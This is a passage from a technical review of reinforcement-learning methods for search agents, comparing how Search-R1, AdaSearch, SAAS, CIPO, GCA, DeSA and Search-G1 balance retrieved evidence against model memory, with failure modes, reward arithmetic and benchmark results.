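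Other examples suggest that strange reasoning doesn't always stop an agent from using documents. In the rugby league example, the successful rollout introduced its search in stilted, slightly wrong English, then retrieved passages about the final and gave the correct name. Fact swaps on garbled rollouts could show how often their answers come from retrieved pages, but nobody has reported such a test.

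Gibberish is probably a late symptom of the breakdowns described above rather than a separate mechanism. Deng and colleagues saw random words appear as the probability of the first action collapsed. Wu and colleagues saw the text turn into mixed letters and symbols, then endless repetition, while entropy rose and later fell. They attribute this to negative advantages outweighing positive ones for most of the run. They prevented collapse in all three models they tested by scaling up positive advantages for the final answer, reducing penalties for useful searches, and using a fixed opening tag.

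### Is rising uncertainty a cause?

In likelihood displacement, rising entropy starts as an effect and then becomes part of the cause through the feedback loop. In the run that Li and colleagues describe, entropy also rises before the ratios collapse, but this order alone doesn't show that rising entropy caused the drift. A flatter distribution does directly produce gibberish, because the software samples rare tokens more often.

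Rising entropy does not seem to cause template collapse or reliably indicate it. When Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the entropy and KL terms, entropy changed much more than mutual information, and performance rarely improved clearly.

When an agent shifts to answering from memory, entropy can rise or fall, depending on how firm that memory is. Nobody measured entropy in the run where the team stopped searching, so we don't know whether the team's answers became guesses or confident recollections.

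The table compares the five failures with the prior-based shift. "Not measured" means no study discussed here has reported the quantity for that failure. Entries marked "expected" follow from the definition of the shift, not from a measurement.

| Failure | Search count | Entropy | Dependence on input | Dependence on documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops searching | Falls to zero | Not measured | Not measured | None, because it retrieves nothing | Falls from 26.0% to 21.8%, then to 19.2% |
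| Likelihood displacement | Nearly constant before the collapse | Rises slowly, then steeply | Not measured | Not measured | Reward rises, then falls to zero |
| Importance-ratio drift | Not measured | Rises, then collapses | Not measured | Not measured | Reward rises, then falls |
| Template collapse | Not measured | Stays high | Falls in the reasoning; not measured in the answer | Not measured separately | Falls after dependence on input does |
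| Gibberish with correct answers | Often rises, then falls to zero | Rises, then falls in runs with similar text | Not measured | Not measured | Some answers stay correct; the score falls later |
| Prior-based shift | Not measured; expected to vary | Not measured; expected to depend on the prior | Not measured; expected to remain for the question | Falls by definition; a judge model found more prior-driven rollouts during one training run | Not measured; expected to depend on the prior |

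## When should an agent rely on its evidence, and what makes it do so?

Researchers have to decide how a search agent should behave before they can correct it, and they disagree. Some want every answer to rest on retrieved text, so they would consider it careless to skip a search. Others want the agent to search only when its memory isn't good enough, and would see the same behavior as efficient.

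### The case for evidence every time

A user can open a page, check its date and compare it with other pages, but can't do any of this with a model's parameters. An answer from memory looks the same whether it is right, out of date or invented. Guo and colleagues add that rewarding correct guesses strengthens the habit of guessing, which does the most harm on obscure subjects, where the model's memory is weakest.

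Even on this side, Liu and colleagues regard a correct answer from memory as legitimate if the document collection doesn't contain the answer. Their training method leaves such rollouts out of the update instead of penalising them.

### The case for memory

In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should search only when necessary. Each search takes time, costs money, exposes the agent to unreliable or malicious pages, and can send private details to an outside service. They found that a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model searched on every test question, although it could answer 27.6% of them from memory.

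In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on the outcome reward alone. By step 50, it searched in nearly every rollout. Later in training, about half of its searches came after it had already retrieved enough evidence.

AdaSearch trains the decision to search separately from the answer:

1. The model practises each question under two prompts, one that allows only memory and one that allows searching. Each prompt has its own group of rollouts, so a correct answer from memory can't lower the advantage of a searched one.
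2. The researchers then sample several memory-only answers to each training question. If at least half are correct, they label the question as answerable from memory.
3. The model learns to reason about a question and predict its label.
4. In use, the model makes this prediction first, and the software then gives it the matching prompt.

With Qwen2.5-3B, this cut the number of searches by roughly a third compared with Search-R1, but average exact match fell from 38.1% to 36.0%. With Llama-3.2-3B, average exact match fell from 40.7% to 39.0%.

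The decisions were much less reliable than these averages suggest. When the models chose to answer from memory, Qwen was correct only 45.1% of the time and Llama 53.0%, averaged over the benchmarks. The agent would probably have got many of the missed questions wrong even with a search, which would explain why overall accuracy fell so little. But a user who took a skipped search as a sign that the model knew the answer would be misled about half the time.

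Lin and colleagues mainly report an F1 score for the decision to skip a search. It combines this precision with recall, the fraction of questions answerable from memory for which the model skipped the search. AdaSearch scored 54.0% with Qwen, against 23.1% for a model that never searches. The 23.1% seems too low, because a model that never searches has a recall of 100%. Recalculating the score from that model's accuracy on each benchmark gives about 36%, still well below AdaSearch's.

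### When the documents are wrong

An agent that always follows its documents is only as reliable as they are. In *ClashEval*, when GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it followed the document 61% of the time, a rate that would have been higher if it had followed documents more readily.

When memory and a page disagree, which one an agent should trust depends on how reliable each is. Suppose memory is right 90% of the time and pages are right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never make the same mistake. Then only memory is right in 27% of all cases, only the page in 7%, and neither in 3%, so memory is right in about 73% of disagreements. If memory is right only 50% of the time and pages 90%, the page is right in about 82% of disagreements.

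An agent can learn when to rely on its evidence only if its training includes unreliable pages. Most of the methods below train on questions whose answers come from Wikipedia, where false pages are rare, so they seldom reward the agent for doubting a document.

### Why a charge for each search can backfire

A simple compromise is to let the agent search but penalize each query. Lin and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.05 for each search. With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's exact-match score was 33.2%, about five points below Search-R1, and the model often skipped searches it needed. Tang and colleagues also tested a fixed penalty. Searching fell sharply, and training collapsed at around step 250.

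The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why such a small penalty has such a large effect. Suppose all five rollouts on a question are correct, and four of them searched once. Those four each earn a reward of 0.95, and the one that used memory earns 1. The mean is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the memory rollout gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5 each. A group with one correct answer and four wrong ones gets the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the 0.05 penalty count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

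A fixed penalty for searching also doesn't adjust to what the model learns during training. In the run that Tang and colleagues studied, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Their method, SAAS, therefore keeps checking what the model can answer. For each question, it produces one group of rollouts with search disabled and one with search enabled:

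| Result | Charge in the search-enabled group |
|---|---|
| Enough rollouts are correct without search | Every search |
| None are correct without search, but some are with it | Only searches beyond the fewest that any correct rollout needed |
| Anything else | None |

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and only once accuracy has stopped improving, so the agent learns to search before it learns to search sparingly.

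A 3-billion-parameter agent trained with SAAS averaged 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 for Search-R1. At 7 billion parameters, it reached 48.7% with 0.97 searches, against 42.9% and 1.25. Another method, HiPRAG, was slightly more accurate at this size (49.8%) but used more than twice as many searches. The search-disabled rollouts increase the compute needed for training. SAAS also gives partial credit for overlapping words, which may account for some of its advantage over Search-R1.

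AdaSearch and SAAS both control when an agent searches. Neither rewards it for using what it finds.

### Rewarding dependence on the results

Guo and colleagues reward that directly with contextual information policy optimization (CIPO), which combines the outcome reward with EALR. EALR compares the probability of the agent's next step with and without the latest results. CIPO standardises the two kinds of reward separately, so that neither dominates because of its scale. Each turn then receives the sum of its own score and all later ones.

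Suppose an agent searches twice and then answers wrongly, with standardised EALR scores of 1.5 and 0.6 for the searches and an outcome score of −0.8. CIPO assigns 1.3 to the first search, −0.2 to the second and −0.8 to the answer. The outcome reward alone would assign −0.8 to all three, so CIPO preserves some credit for a search that influenced the agent.

In CIPO's published equations, the score for a set of results goes to the turn whose query retrieved them and to the turns before it. The next turn, in which the agent uses the results, doesn't receive that score. If the code matches the equations, CIPO reinforces queries that return influential text more directly than it reinforces the reasoning that uses the text.

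The judge model classified 41.9% of rollouts from the CIPO-trained agent as evidence-driven, compared with 29.9% for IGPO. CIPO also had a higher average F1 than IGPO at 7 billion parameters (0.504 vs. 0.457).

Results for the 3-billion-parameter model show why the outcome reward is still necessary:

| Reward | Rollouts that relied on supporting evidence | Rollouts that relied on irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
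|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 18.6% | 12.4% | 0.336 |
| EALR only | 43.8% | 31.7% | 0.393 |
| Both | 55.2% | 10.6% | 0.456 |

On its own, EALR rewards an agent for being influenced by any text, even irrelevant text. The outcome reward corrects for this because irrelevant text rarely leads to the right answer.

Guo and colleagues tested this further by changing which text the mask covered while keeping the outcome reward. When the mask covered only passages that didn't support the answer, the agent relied on irrelevant evidence in 45.3% of rollouts and its F1 was 0.345. When the mask covered only supporting passages, reliance on supporting evidence rose to 62.5% and F1 was 0.448, slightly below CIPO's. That version requires someone to label the supporting passages in advance.

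The size of CIPO's benefit depends on the baseline. In the comparison of rewards, the 7-billion-parameter agent trained on outcomes alone had an F1 of 0.372, 13 points below CIPO. In a separate comparison of training algorithms, GRPO reached 0.429 with the same model, 7.5 points below CIPO. The extra scoring made each training step 5% to 9% slower, but it adds no computation when the agent is used.

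### Separate credit for searching and answering

Liu and colleagues keep the outcome reward but no longer give every token in a rollout the same advantage. Their method, grounded credit assignment (GCA), divides the rollout into the searches up to the first hit, any later searches, and the answer. It then makes a small adjustment to each part. The published settings imply these maximum changes, as a percentage of the original advantage's size:

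| Rollout | Searches up to the first hit | Later searches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, correct answer | +5% | −1% | +10% |
| Hit, wrong answer | +5% | −2% | −10% |
| No hit, correct answer, although the collection contains it | None | −2% | −1% |

In the second row, an original advantage of −0.82 could become −0.78 for the query that found the page and −0.90 for the answer. The adjustment cannot change an advantage's sign. Another score, based on entropy and margin, determines how much of the allowed change each token receives.

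Such small changes can still matter when the ordinary advantages cancel out. In the earlier example with ten rollouts, the five with a hit had a total advantage of zero when three rollouts in each half were correct. A 5% adjustment to their useful searches raises that total to about +0.24. When four of the five rollouts without a hit were correct instead, the total for those with a hit was −1.09, and the same adjustment raises it only to −0.84. GCA can therefore favour searching when the advantages are evenly balanced, but it can't reverse a strong preference for memory.

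| | 3B, Search-R1 | 3B, GCA | 30B, Search-R1 | 30B, GCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 37.4% | 43.1% | 46.3% | 52.6% |
| Hit rate | 45.8% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| Accuracy given a hit | 66.0% | 66.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% |
| Grounded share | 76.9% | 93.4% | 92.3% | 94.1% |

The smaller model improved mainly because it found the answer more often. Its accuracy after a hit barely changed, whereas the larger model also improved on that measure. GCA raised the smaller model's grounded share to 96.0% on Bamboogle, where Search-R1 training had lowered it to 42.9%.

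A correct answer from memory loses at most 1% of its credit under GCA, so this penalty is unlikely to explain such a large change. Better searching is a more plausible cause. Finding more pages also raises the grounded share, even if the agent would have given the same answers without them. Fact swaps could show how many of the additional supported answers depended on the pages.

GCA works only within a fairly narrow range of adjustment sizes. Multiplying all the adjustments by 1.5 reduced the smaller model's exact match to 36.9%, slightly below Search-R1's. A version with no upper limit became unstable within 145 steps. GCA also needs reference answers during training to detect hits and to check whether the collection contains the answer.

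#### Learning to search first

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) present DeSA, a method that trains an agent to find evidence and to answer in separate stages. In the first stage, the agent earns a reward of 1 if any retrieved text contains the correct answer, regardless of the answer it gives. In the second stage, the reward depends only on the final answer.

DeSA raised the hit rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 59.5% under outcome training to 64.5%, and reduced the share of rollouts with no search, a repeated query or an invalid query from 23.4% to 7.0%. Its average exact match over seven benchmarks was 36.3%, compared with 33.6% for Search-R1.

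It is hard to know when to switch to the second stage. In the first stage, exact match peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly, while the hit rate kept rising. The agent was learning to retrieve answers without giving them. When Wang and colleagues switched after this drop, the second stage took much longer to recover and was less stable.

They also tried a single training stage in which half the reward was for retrieving the answer and half for giving it, which scored 35.0%, below DeSA but above Search-R1. By contrast, the small retrieval bonus that Jin, Yoon and colleagues tested usually lowered accuracy. One difference is that their bonus applied only to wrong answers. In the half-and-half version, a correct answer earns 1 if the agent also retrieved it and 0.5 if not, so the reward favors looking for support even when the agent remembers the answer.

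### Rewarding evidence only where memory fails

Cheng and colleagues combine the two positions in Search-G1, which rewards answering correctly from memory when the model can reliably do so, and rewards dependence on documents when it can't.

Two small classifiers read the model's internal state. One estimates b, the probability that the model could answer without searching. The other estimates d, the probability that its answer would change if someone deleted the retrieved text but kept the agent's reasoning. Correct answers then earn:

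- after a search: 1 + λ × d × (1 − b), minus η if the agent searched more than once
- without a search: 1 + α × b

The weights λ, α and η are set so that a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. In an invented example, λ is 0.5, α is 0.3, d is 0.9 and the agent searches once. If b is 0.1, the reward is about 1.41 for the searched answer and 1.03 for an answer from memory. If b is 0.9, the reward is about 1.05 for the searched answer and 1.27 for the one from memory, so the incentive favours memory.

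Cheng and colleagues train the classifiers on tests in which the model answers without searching or with the retrieved text deleted. Using the classifiers saves the time of repeating these tests for every rollout, but they go out of date as the agent changes. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the researchers measured how well each classifier separated the two outcomes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the 3-billion-parameter model, classifiers that had not been updated scored 0.59 for dependence on evidence and 0.48 for sufficient memory by step 150, while regularly retrained ones scored 0.88 and 0.79. Search-G1 therefore retrains both classifiers every 25 updates, using 300 separate questions.

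#### What happened when the facts changed

Cheng and colleagues also ran a form of fact swap. They took correct answers that followed a search, changed a fact in the documents that contained the answer, and counted how often the agent kept its original answer. These are the results on Natural Questions for 3-billion-parameter agents:

| Agent | Exact match | Kept its answer after the change | Searches per question |
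|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained to search | 25.0% | 6.9% | 2.2 |
| Search-R1 | 35.2% | 4.9% | 3.3 |
| IGPO | 41.4% | 5.6% | 3.0 |
| SAAS | 42.8% | 4.5% | 2.1 |
| Search-G1 | 45.3% | 3.4% | 2.1 |

Search-G1 did best on all three measures, but the low rates for every agent are more striking. After outcome training, Search-R1 kept its original answer less often than the untrained agent. SAAS searched much less than Search-R1 but was no more likely to ignore a changed fact. At least on this benchmark, neither outcome training nor fewer searches made the agents less responsive to their documents.

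These rates seem hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' study, in which a judge classified about 41% of IGPO's correct answers as prior-driven. But the two studies used different questions, may have used different model sizes, and measured different things. When an agent suspects the answer and then finds a page that confirms it, either source is enough to produce the answer. A judge may classify that answer as prior-driven, yet the agent may still change it when the page changes.

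In the swap test, an answer can change without matching the new fact, because the edit may have only confused the agent. The test also covers only correct answers given after a search, so it leaves out questions where the agent ignored a good page and answered wrongly.

Search-G1's advantage is smaller in a broader comparison. On 600 shared questions, it gave a correct and supported answer 36.0% of the time, compared with 35.5% for an agent trained with GPT-5 as a judge. The difference is well within the margin of error, but Search-G1 doesn't need an outside judge during training.

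### Comparing results across studies

Three of these studies report exact match for Search-R1 and their own method with the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the same seven benchmarks:

| Study | Search-R1 | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 33.6% | DeSA, 36.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 37.4% | GCA, 43.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | 38.1% | AdaSearch, 36.0% |

Search-R1's scores differ by 4.5 points across the studies, more than DeSA's improvement over its own baseline. DeSA's score is also below Search-R1's in the other two studies. Differences in training data and set-up can therefore matter as much as the method, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies.

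The evidence also comes mostly from one setting. All six training methods used Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, though AdaSearch also tested a small Llama model and GCA also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B. The questions have short reference answers, and most of the agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Larger models can answer more questions from memory, which changes how often a search is worthwhile. An agent that writes long reports from the live web has no single reference answer to match, so most of these rewards would need a different way to check success.

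### Rewarding "I don't know"

When an agent's memory and documents both fail, it can still usefully decline to answer. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier method, R-Tuning, that teaches models to refuse questions they can't answer. Reinforcement learning can encourage the same behavior by rewarding abstention more than a wrong answer but less than a right one.

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r, answering has the higher expected score only when the agent's chance of being right is above r. With r at 0.4, an agent that gives its best answer a probability of 0.5 should answer, while one that gives three answers a probability of 1/3 each should abstain.

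GRPO complicates a reward for abstaining in the same way it complicates a penalty for searching. Suppose one of five rollouts abstains and receives 0.4, while the other four are wrong and receive 0. The abstaining rollout gets an advantage of +2, the same as if it had answered correctly, and the others get −0.5. On difficult questions, an agent could therefore learn to abstain before it learns to search well. Introducing the abstention reward later in training, as SAAS does with its search penalty, might reduce that risk.

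Abstention training also doesn't determine whether an answer comes from memory or from the retrieved documents. An agent that is 95% confident in a remembered answer will give it whether or not it has read the documents. When the memory is wrong, a reward for abstaining helps only if the agent learns to recognise such mistakes.

### Changing the prompt or the output probabilities

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to answer only from the documents. This worked well in Mohammadi's small pilot, but in *In RAG We Trust?* a similar instruction kept a model from giving correct answers it could have given from memory. The instruction is therefore worth trying, but it needs to be tested on each model.

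Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes the probabilities while the model writes. At each token, the software runs the model with and without the documents, then calculates

score = (1 + α) × log p(token | question, documents) − α × log p(token | question)

It converts the scores back into probabilities that add up to 1. The weight α controls how strongly the method amplifies the documents' effect, and at α = 0 the output is unchanged.

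In the earlier example of partial document use, the prior gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the half-used document moved them to 0.27, 0.62 and 0.11. Context-aware decoding with α = 1 changes them to about 0.10, 0.86 and 0.04, so the model follows the document much more closely.

But the method can only amplify an influence that already exists. If the model ignores the document completely, the two distributions are identical and the formula changes nothing. The method also amplifies the influence of false documents as readily as that of true ones. Running the model twice for each token adds computation. If a search agent's reasoning already repeats what the documents say, the comparison underestimates their influence.

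A fixed α can also exaggerate small differences when memory and documents largely agree. *AdaCAD* (2024) therefore sets the weight separately at each token, increasing it as the two distributions differ more. This reduces unnecessary changes, but the size of a disagreement doesn't show which source is right.
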